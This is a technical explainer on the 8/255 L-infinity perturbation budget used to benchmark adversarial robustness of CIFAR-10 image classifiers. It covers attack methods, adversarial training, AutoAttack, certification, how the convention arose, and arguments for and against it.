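# The 8/255 L-infinity perturbation budget as the standard test of adversarial robustness

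## What a budget of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong. For an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, the change can be so slight that a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference. Since about 2017, most researchers have used the same test to compare defenses. An attacker may change each colour value in small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. This limit is called a perturbation budget of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. The model's score is the number of altered photographs it still classifies correctly.

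This combination of dataset, norm and number, here called the convention, gives each model a single percentage, its accuracy on attacked photographs. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that 98 defended models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, averaged 87.49% accuracy on unaltered photographs and 53.44% on attacked ones. Researchers disagree about whether a model that scores higher on attacked photographs also resists larger changes, other kinds of change, or unforeseen attacks better.

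### The images, the norms and the number

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, including 1,000 test images from each class. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a model receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, lists these values as 8-bit integers, or whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing them by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, where a change of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031.

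A value of 120 may therefore become anything from 112 to 128. The range is shorter near the ends of the scale. For example, a 3 may become anything from 0 to 11, because no pixel can be darker than 0. All 3,072 values may change at once, and each may go up or down independently of the others. If we count only whole-number values, an image with no value near either end has 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted versions, a number with about 3,780 digits.

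A norm condenses such a list of changes into one size. If δ stands for the list and δᵢ for the change to the i-th value, the four norms in common use are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0.$$

The L-infinity size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value, the L2 size is its straight-line length, the L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L0 size (not strictly a norm) is the number of values changed. Suppose an attacker raises one value by 8 steps, lowers another by 3 and leaves the rest alone. The L-infinity size is then 8 steps, the L2 size is about 8.5 steps, the L1 size is 11 steps, and the L0 size is 2 values. If the attacker instead moves all 3,072 values by 8 steps, the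 L-infinity size is still 8 steps, but the L1 size is 24,576 steps.

The L-infinity norm doesn't limit how many values can change, which gives the attacker a good deal of power. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) calculates the effect for a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n values, the weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by εmn. With ε = 8/255, n = 3,072 and m = 0.1, the shift is about 9.6. Moving a single value of average weight by the same amount shifts the output by about 0.003.

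The same paper gives a rationale for the L-infinity norm. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than that. A budget of 8/255 is eight times as coarse, so this rationale does not justify it without the further assumption that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the leaderboard, states this assumption when it adopts thresholds from earlier work, chosen so that the true label should stay the same.

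### The threat model and the score

Security researchers begin with a threat model, which states whom they are defending against. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the standard 8/255 test, the attacker's goal is to make the model predict any wrong class. The attacker may change the image by at most 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, and every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. The attacker also knows the model completely, including its parameters, a setting known as white-box. This follows an old principle of cryptography that a defense should hold even when the enemy knows how it works.

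A threat model also limits what counts as breaking a defense. If a defense is claimed to resist L2 changes up to a certain size, Carlini and colleagues write, fooling it with a small L-infinity change is useful research but does not break the defense, because the claim did not cover such changes.

Robust accuracy is the score. For a model f and N test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, it is

$$\mathrm{RA}(f,\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\},$$

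where the term in braces contributes 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and δ ranges only over changes that keep the image valid. The minimum makes this a worst-case measure. One successful perturbation among all those permitted is enough to lose the image, however harmless the others are. With ε = 0 the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

Testing with random noise of the same size cannot replace a search for perturbations that cause failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

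### Finding a bad perturbation

Computing the minimum exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves it efficiently in general) even for networks with a single layer. Attacks search instead, and most use the model's loss, a number that is low when the model gives the right class a high probability and high when it does not. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss to find whether raising each pixel value slightly would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.

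The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses this information once:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss. Each pixel value moves by the whole budget, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative. For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, this is the most damaging change within the budget. But a deep network is nonlinear, so a direction that raises the loss at the original image may lower it farther away.

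Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks again after each small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack, with the update rule

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size α is smaller than the budget. The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range.

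An image of two grey pixels, with values 120 and 200, shows the difference. Let a and b be the changes to them in steps, and suppose that the loss rises by a + 2b − b²/4 and that the model errs once the rise exceeds 11. At the start the gradient is (1, 2), positive for both pixels. The one-step attack moves both up by 8, to 128 and 208. The loss rises by 8 + 16 − 16 = 8, and the model is still right. PGD with a step size of 2 takes another route:

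| Step | Gradient before the step | Pixels after the step | Pixels after projection | Total rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 122, 202 | 122, 202 | 5 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 124, 204 | 124, 204 | 8 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 126, 204 | 126, 204 | 10 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 128, 204 | 128, 204 | 12 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | 130, 204 | 128, 204 | 12 |

After two steps the gradient for the second pixel is zero, so that pixel stays at 204 while the first keeps increasing. The model misclassifies the image after the fourth step. The fifth step would take the first pixel outside its allowed range, so the projection sets it back to 128. The one-step attack had moved the second pixel past 204, the value that raises the loss most, and this cancelled all the loss it had gained from that pixel.

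Real networks show the same gap. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255, starting PGD from a random point within the budget. The network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is named.

### Training against the attack

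That network owed its resistance to adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues state as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i).$$

The attacker solves the inner part by finding the permitted change to each training image that makes the loss as high as possible, and the defender solves the outer part by choosing parameters that keep this worst loss low on average. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to classify the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2, which adds seven rounds of gradient computation per batch.

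The attack used in training matters as much as the one used in testing. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step attack at the larger budgets, the network learned to classify the narrow set of images that attack produces but had no resistance to PGD. They also found that small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image, while wider ones learned the task.

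If the inner maximum were exact, a low value would guarantee low loss for every perturbation within the budget. But PGD finds a perturbation with high loss that may not be the highest. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Lipschitz Thinking* that adversarial training therefore minimizes a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and that its results still have to be measured with known attacks.

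### AutoAttack, and the difference between surviving and proving

PGD can also fail against a network that isn't robust. If the network is extremely confident, its gradient can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack to catch such cases without hand-tuning. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, and Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. One defense in their study kept 89.48% accuracy against the first version of PGD and 0.00% against the second. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy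 than the original paper for 48 of 49 defended models, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein call it a minimal test and don't claim that it is the strongest attack possible.

AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 model from 47.04% to 44.04%. The model therefore misclassifies at least 55.96% of test images in the worst case. AutoAttack's four attacks failed on the remaining images, but another attack might succeed, so any attack-based score is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

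Certified methods prove that no permitted change to a given image alters the prediction. One technique, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with its whole range (112 to 128 in place of 120) and carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, the prediction cannot change. The ranges widen at each layer, so the proof can fail even when the model is robust. Another approach builds a network whose scores cannot change faster than a known rate, its Lipschitz constant. If that rate is 1 in the L-infinity norm, a change of 8/255 can lower the leading score by at most 8/255 and raise another class's score by at most the same amount, so a lead above 16/255 proves that the prediction cannot change. The share of images that are both correctly classified and proven safe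 is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

The gap between the two bounds depends heavily on the training method. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained one network with certification in mind. Under the convention it scored 36.69% against AutoAttack and 35.84% by proof, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of less than one point. An adversarially trained network of the same design scored 41.99% against AutoAttack, but the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe within its limit of 1,000 seconds, which leaves the network's true robustness almost entirely unknown.

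Certification also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The certified network classified 53.69% of them correctly, against 73.55% for the other network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) acknowledges that networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant hold the best certified results at 8/255. One of them, SortNet, reaches 40.39% in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. The best attack-based score that Bunzel lists is 75.28%. These two figures come from different networks, so they are not lower and upper bounds on the robustness of one network, but the gap between them explains why the leaderboard ranks defenses by their accuracy under attack.

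### A dataset, a norm and a number

The convention combines three choices that a researcher could make separately, the first of which is the dataset. At the same norm and budget, Bunzel finds an average robust accuracy of 53.44% on CIFAR-10 and 32.12% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, though the two averages cover different sets of models.

The budget can change while the dataset and norm stay the same. Melis and colleagues also trained and certified a CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, where the certified share was 65.08%, compared with 35.84% at 8/255.

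The norm is hard to change without also changing the number, because a budget only has meaning relative to the norm that measures it. In the L2 norm, a budget of 8/255 would let an attacker change one value by 8 steps, or all 3,072 values by about a seventh of a step each. The leaderboard's L2 ranking for CIFAR-10 therefore uses a budget of 0.5, and a model's score there measures robustness to a different set of perturbations than its score under the 8/255 L-infinity convention.

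## How one norm and one number became the default

One of the earliest attacks on deep networks searched for the smallest change, measured in the L2 norm, that would make a network predict a chosen wrong class (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018). It set no budget in advance, so the size of the change varied from image to image. But the search was slow, and rounding the image to 8 bits could sometimes undo the change.

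### From sensor precision to pixel steps

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs a budget because it moves every pixel value by exactly that amount. They argue that a classifier should ignore changes too fine for an 8-bit image to record. This argument favours the L-infinity norm because rounding acts on each value separately. If the original values are whole numbers, rounding removes a change of 0.4 steps whether it affects one value or all 3,072 in a 32×32 colour image. The argument also assumes that the classes are well separated, so that a change too small to record never alters an image's correct class.

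Only one of their three budgets follows from this argument. For GoogLeNet, which classifies ImageNet photographs, they used 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network has converted it to real numbers. (One step is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so GoogLeNet's scale must be nearly twice as wide.) For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used 0.25, or about 64 steps. They reasoned that an MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, so a classifier should cope with changes of up to a quarter of the scale in either direction, and that people can still read the altered digits. The attack made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of the digits at this budget.

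On CIFAR-10, Goodfellow's team used a budget of 0.1, without giving a reason, and reached an error rate of 87.15%. That budget is not directly comparable to the modern one of 0.031 because the team attacked preprocessed images. The values in those images had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so 0.1 was a fifth of a standard deviation. Raw CIFAR-10 values on the 0 to 1 scale have a standard deviation of about 0.25. If the preprocessing only stretched the scale, the equivalent budget would be 0.05, or about 13/255. There is no fixed equivalent if it adjusted each image by a different amount.

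In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) stated budgets in steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values. They attacked an ImageNet classifier on 50,000 photographs with budgets from 2 to 128. The one-step attack halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed about level up to 32 and fell almost to zero at 128, where the noise made the pictures unrecognizable to people too. In their other experiments, they printed attacked images and photographed them with a phone, using budgets no higher than 16. They wrote that changes of that size look like slight noise, if anyone notices them at all, and already cause many errors. They thus based their limit on what people notice and no longer on the smallest change an image file can store, which is one step.

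Later that year Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, brought adversarial training to ImageNet and tested at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. At 8, a one-step attack left an ordinary network with 27.2% accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 74.5%. An iterative attack at the same budget cut the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 3.0%. They gave 8 no special status and advised against training at any single budget, because their networks then became robust only at that budget. Instead, they drew a new budget between 0 and 16 at random for each training example.

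Google Brain, where Kurakin worked, ran a public competition on the same principle for the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference. The organizers gave each batch of 100 ImageNet-like pictures a budget drawn at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They told the attacking program the budget and reduced any larger change to that limit. In the final round, 107 defenses faced 156 attacks. The winning defense averaged 95.3% across the attacks but scored 11.8% against the one that hurt it most, and the best worst-case score of any defense was 53.6%. So by October 2017, a large contest was using the L-infinity norm with four different budgets.

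### The number 8 on CIFAR-10

A few months earlier, Mądry and colleagues had settled on a budget of 8 for training and testing their CIFAR-10 networks, which they, like Kurakin's group, expressed in pixel steps. They chose the L-infinity norm because it had "recently been studied as a natural notion" of adversarial change, citing Goodfellow's group, and they called fuller measures of perceptual similarity an important subject for later research. They didn't explain why they chose 8, or why they used 0.3 on MNIST. They may have taken the 8 from the ImageNet training study, which they cite and which tested budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

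Mądry's group noted that the norm also makes the attack's step size easier to choose, because each step moves every value by the same amount.

Researchers had little agreement on budgets at the time. Mądry's group pointed out that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who can move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which a classifier could label correctly only by luck. A budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, was cautious by comparison.

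The network's 45.8% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD gave later researchers a baseline to beat. A network of the same design scored 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training, about eight points more than the robust one. Attacks computed on a separately trained copy, without access to the robust network itself, reduced its accuracy to 64.2%. Mądry's group called its robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". On MNIST, their network kept 89.3% accuracy at a budget of 0.3 against the strongest attack they tried. That left little room for improvement, whereas the CIFAR-10 network still misclassified more than half the test images under attack, which may be one reason later work concentrated on CIFAR-10.

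In July 2017 the group made the same budget a rule of a public contest. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) released the training code and design of a CIFAR-10 network but kept secret its weights, the numbers it had learned in training. Anyone could submit altered versions of the 10,000 test images. No pixel value could differ from the original by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and a script checked each submission against this limit. The group also published a fingerprint of the model file so that anyone could later check that it had not changed. The best of the opening entries, which used images made by running PGD on a similar network, reduced the secret network's accuracy to 63.39%.

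On 10 December 2017, the network's developers released its weights and opened a second ranking for attackers who could see the whole model. Twenty steps of PGD lowered its accuracy to 47.04%. An outside researcher, Tianhang Zheng, lowered it to 44.71% in August 2018, and AutoAttack reached 44.04% in 2020. Almost three years of stronger attacks had reduced the first white-box score by three percentage points. Few defenses of that period held up as well against new attacks, and this stability made the network, with its budget of 8, a dependable reference. Its developers had hoped that future defenses would use a similar format, which they wrote would make results easier to reproduce and compare.

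### Why the budget stuck

Many competing defenses failed when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), among others, built attacks tailored to them. Several had obstructed the attacker's search without making the network more robust. Adversarial training held up, and a second reference model soon joined the first. It came from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. TRADES adds a penalty when a network's prediction for an attacked image differs from its prediction for the original, and the weight of the penalty sets the balance between accuracy on unaltered images and robustness. According to Croce and colleagues, researchers commonly tested new L-infinity attacks on just these two models. Croce's team thought this sample was too small and suspected that some attacks had begun to overfit to the two models.

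Both networks were trained at 8/255 or very close to it, so that was the natural budget for testing them. At a much larger budget, a low score could have resulted from the mismatch with training as easily as from the strength of the new attack.

TRADES used a budget of 0.031, which is 8/255 rounded to three decimal places, or about 7.9/255. In a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard that Carlini saved around 2024, notes mark seven of the 94 defended models, including TRADES, for using 0.031 instead of 8/255. Later teams probably started from existing code and kept its budget, though they may have chosen the same rounded figure independently. The notes also show how firmly established 8/255 was by then, since they record a difference of only about 0.1/255.

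A dispute over the testing platform DeepSec shows the convention becoming a standard of good practice. Ling and colleagues had built DeepSec to run many attacks against many defenses. According to Croce and colleagues, Carlini objected in a 2019 critique that DeepSec reported average results over several attacks instead of the worst result, tested defenses under threat models they had not been trained for, and used excessively large perturbations.

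The objection to averages applies at any budget, as the winning defense in the NIPS competition had shown. The other two objections depend on what a defense claims to do. A rule against testing a defense beyond its stated limits is fair to the defense, but it discourages researchers from learning how far its robustness extends. A critic also needs some idea of the right size to call a perturbation excessive, and by 2019 the budgets in earlier papers could provide one.

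RobustBench then built the same preferences into a public ranking. It grew out of a leaderboard for AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues say one advantage over earlier benchmarks is that its threat models match the ones used in training. They followed earlier papers in setting the CIFAR-10 budget at 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Once the leaderboard was running, researchers had a reason to use the same budget in new papers.

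The entry rules exclude defenses that have gradients of zero almost everywhere, make random choices, or solve an optimization problem for each image they classify. Standard attacks tend to overestimate the robustness of all three kinds. Teams may train at another budget, but the organizers run AutoAttack on every submission at 8/255, so a network trained for larger changes or for another norm is ranked only on a test it was not built for.

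The software makes the choice of budget easy to overlook. In the RobustBench paper, the example for evaluating a model is a single line of code that specifies the dataset and the norm but not the budget. In their tutorial, Croce and colleagues download a robust network and attack it with two software libraries, both times at 8/255. By the time the paper appeared, users could download more than 80 models this way.

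Following the convention also saves work. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) proposes a low-compute form of adversarial training, follows an existing benchmark exactly at 8/255, and reruns none of the competing methods. Its network scores 50.45% against AutoAttack, 0.46 points above the strongest published low-compute method. A margin that small is meaningful only if everyone measures the same way. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and omitted one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and its scores were about half a point above those on the leaderboard. A different budget would distort such comparisons far more. Reviewers probably added to the pressure, since they would have no familiar score to compare with a result at an unusual budget.

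In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences held in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results at only one budget, five at two or more, and five examined a wide range. Three of the five that examined a wide range studied randomized smoothing, a certification method that produces results across a range of budgets because it yields a separate safe distance for each image. The count covers all datasets and norms, so it doesn't show that all twelve single-budget papers used 8/255. For CIFAR-10 in the L-infinity norm, Risse's group found that the usual values were 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and found no stated reason for any of them.

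### Other datasets

Researchers also applied the budget to new datasets, where the original reasons for it may not apply. Croce and colleagues use 8/255 for CIFAR-100, whose images are the same size as CIFAR-10's. For ImageNet they use 4/255, which is at the low end of what Kurakin's group and the NIPS competition had tried. A smaller budget makes some sense there, because ImageNet pictures have many more pixel values and small changes to many values add up. But Croce's team took this number, too, from earlier papers. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* uses 8/255 even for Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

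Of the 186 robust models that Bunzel took from RobustBench, 136 are ranked at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with 98 for CIFAR-10 and 38 for CIFAR-100. Another 30 are ImageNet models ranked at 4/255 in the same norm, and the remaining 20 belong to the L2 ranking. Almost nine in ten models are therefore ranked in the L-infinity norm, and nearly three in four at 8/255.

Recent work treats 8/255 as needing no explanation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls it "the standard perturbation budget", and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses it for every attack unless the text specifies otherwise.

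### From 44% to 74%

A fixed test lets researchers track progress. The table shows some of the main steps up to 2023, with scores and training notes from Carlini's saved copy of the leaderboard. The two numbers in a network's name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic design.

| Year | Main change | Images beyond CIFAR-10 | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training against PGD | None | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.04% |
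| 2019 | TRADES | None | WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled extra images | Outside images | WideResNet-28-10 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network | Outside images | WideResNet-70-16 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | New ways of varying the training images | Outside images | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Better image generator | 50 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Redesigned network | 50 million generated | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% |

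TRADES added nine points without extra images or a larger network. After that, most of the gain came from more data and larger networks. Two entries from 2020 separate these effects fairly well, because the same team trained the same large architecture with and without outside images. It scored 65.87% with them and 57.14% without. A smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, which the team also trained with outside images, scored 62.76%. The extra data therefore added almost nine points and the larger network about three.

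Researchers later replaced outside images with ones generated by diffusion models, programs that learn to turn random noise into pictures. The leaderboard doesn't count generated images as extra data, so a network can train on 50 million of them, a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and still be listed as using no extra data.

The clearest measurement of the effect of generated training images comes from Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented at a 2025 conference. They used vision transformers, networks that divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. Trained only on the CIFAR-10 photographs, their smaller network scored 56.85% against 40 steps of PGD at 8/255. It scored 73.77% when trained on a mixture of nine parts generated images to one part real ones. With 50 million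 generated images alone it scored 73.56%, so the real photographs were almost unnecessary at that scale.

Wu's group then raised scores without a new idea about what makes a classifier robust, by using a larger network and training for longer. This time they tested with AutoAttack. The smaller network scored 71.31% after 2,000 passes through the training data and 72.52% after 6,000. The larger one scored 72.17% after the shorter training and 74.97% after 10,000 passes.

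The leaderboard's current top entry is also a very large network, a WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Croce and colleagues' table lists its accuracy as 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack, and the latter is almost 30 points higher than for the Mądry group's network. Part of that gain comes from better classification in general, since the older network classified only 87.14% of unaltered images correctly. But attacks also changed a smaller share of the newer network's initially correct answers, about a fifth compared with about half for the older one.

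Bunzel ranks another model first, at 75.28%. It comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which describes an add-on for already robust networks. The add-on blocks small variations around the average of each internal signal. Bunzel's figure is the AutoAttack score, while the leaderboard ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. By that measure, the MeanSparse model scores 73.10% and ranks second, half a percentage point behind the top entry, which has the same network design.

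The ranking has not changed since then. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still placed the Bartoldson network first in June 2026, and none of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel collected in July 2026 dates from after 2024. Wu's group reported 74.97%, which is higher than the top entry's score, but their network is not on the list.

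## The case for a fixed, small L-infinity budget

The convention's defenders value it as a well-defined research problem rather than a realistic picture of attacks. Carlini and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, Kurakin and Mądry, write that norm-based threat models are highly limited and match real threats imperfectly, but they recommend working on them because an exact problem helps researchers build defenses in a principled way. Mądry and colleagues took a similar view in 2017, calling robustness against well-defined attackers "an important stepping stone towards fully resistant deep learning models".

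### A claim that altered images can refute

Many early papers on defenses showed only that a method stopped certain known attacks. Mądry and colleagues objected that such results gave no clear guarantee, since a stronger attack might exist. They first fixed the set of allowed changes, then trained the network to withstand all of them. A network that fully succeeded would resist any attack limited to those changes, including attacks not yet invented, because it would classify every altered image correctly, however the attacker found it.

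A fixed set also makes a claim of robustness refutable. Carlini and colleagues argue that every defense needs a threat model for this reason, even a defense built for purposes other than security. Without one, they write, a claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute. An attacker with no limits can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, which changes any good classifier's answer but reveals nothing about its robustness. Under the convention, a critic who doubts that a network keeps 60% accuracy has to produce altered test images that push it below 60%. Anyone can then check the result by subtracting the originals to confirm that no value changed by more than 8 steps, and running the network on the altered images.

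Confirming such a claim is much harder. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and compared this with cryptography, where a cipher need only withstand attackers with realistic computing power. They conceded that there might be a few much worse perturbations that PGD rarely finds. Later attacks lowered their own CIFAR-10 network's score only slightly, which fits the conjecture.

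A proof would remove the remaining doubt, but it needs a simple set of allowed perturbations. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that nobody can formally specify when two images mean the same thing. A second network could measure their similarity, but an attacker might fool both it and the classifier, making any proof that relied on it worthless. The L-infinity norm avoids this problem because it simply limits each pixel value to an interval. The drawback is that the resulting set only approximates what researchers care about.

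### What a failure implies

Carlini's team, the RobustBench developers and others also defend the test as a necessary condition for robustness. Carlini and colleagues write that a model that resists small norm-bounded changes may still not be robust in more realistic settings, but one that fails to resist them will almost certainly fail there too. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues give a reason in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), arguing that any reasonable definition of "imperceptible" should include small L-infinity changes, though they admit the term has no exact definition.

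The logic is easiest to see with sets. Let S be the changes that the convention permits and T the changes open to some freer attacker. If T contains all of S, the freer attacker can use every perturbation that works under the convention, so for any model f

$$S \subseteq T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{RA}_T(f) \le \mathrm{RA}_S(f),$$

where RA is robust accuracy. A score at 8/255 is therefore a ceiling. A network that keeps 30% accuracy under the convention keeps at most 30% against the freer attacker, and nobody needs to run a second test to know that it is unsafe.

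This ceiling holds only if T contains S, and for many practical attackers it does not. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can change a few pixels a great deal but cannot adjust every value in the camera's image by a chosen amount. A network could therefore fail the 8/255 test and still resist stickers. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that critics call the norm-bounded attacker both too weak, because real attackers have other options, and too strong, because it needs complete control of the input. They respond mainly to the first criticism, but the second weakens the claim of necessity more. When Carlini's team write "almost certainly", they are judging how networks behave, and the set logic alone cannot support that judgement.

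Ceilings also don't determine how models rank against a freer attacker. Suppose network A keeps 74% accuracy under the convention and network B keeps 65%, but a freer attacker reduces A to 10% and B to 30%. Both stay below their ceilings, yet B is the better choice against that attacker. The necessary-condition argument is therefore a good reason to reject models with very low scores, but a much weaker reason to prefer the model with the highest score.

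When neither of two sets of perturbations contains the other, a classifier can resist either one without resisting the other. Rotating a photograph can move a dark edge onto a bright background and change some values by 100 steps, which is far outside the budget, and almost none of the noise patterns within the budget are rotations. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, in a simple statistical model of data, gaining robustness to one kind of change can reduce robustness to another. The paper states that this model is far simpler than real images, so the proof shows that such a conflict is possible but not how often it occurs.

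Mangal and colleagues nevertheless call norm-based robustness the bedrock for other kinds. Part of their argument is that tools developed for bounded pixel changes can be reused. A rotation is not a small change in pixel values, but it is described by a single number, the angle, which researchers can limit to, say, 10 degrees either way before applying the same tools. This is a good reason to have studied the simpler problem first. But a network trained against pixel noise does not become resistant to rotation merely because the same mathematics applies to both. Mangal's team also cite experiments in which the robustness itself carried over, and that claim needs separate testing.

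### Comparable scores and exposed defenses

A shared setting lets researchers compare defenses built by different teams. Carlini and colleagues write that comparing a defense against L-infinity changes with one against L0 changes is not meaningful, because the two are designed to resist different kinds of change. They also warn that two teams using the same setting can each claim the better defense if each picks its own attack. They recommend counting a defense as failing on an image if any one attack succeeds, as AutoAttack does.

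A fixed budget also gives evaluators ways to catch their own mistakes. Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks:

- A repeated attack such as PGD should do at least as well as a one-step attack.
- Doubling the number of steps should not make the attack noticeably stronger. If it does, the first run stopped too early.
- Accuracy should fall as the budget grows and eventually reach the level of guessing. On CIFAR-10, noise with an L-infinity size of 0.2, or about 51 steps, already makes most pictures unrecognizable.

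Long use of one setting also shows evaluators how attacks normally behave. The same guide reports that attacks with full access to a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 generally converge within about 100 iterations with a step size of 1. If an attack is still improving after several hundred iterations, the evaluator has reason to suspect that the defense is misdirecting the attack.

The defense k-Winners-Take-All shows how these checks work. In each layer, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can then switch many outputs on or off, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues measured 18.50% with AutoAttack and noticed that its gradient-free Square Attack had succeeded on many images where the gradient-based attacks had failed. This is a warning sign because gradient-based attacks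 have more information and should do better. When they ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other attacks.

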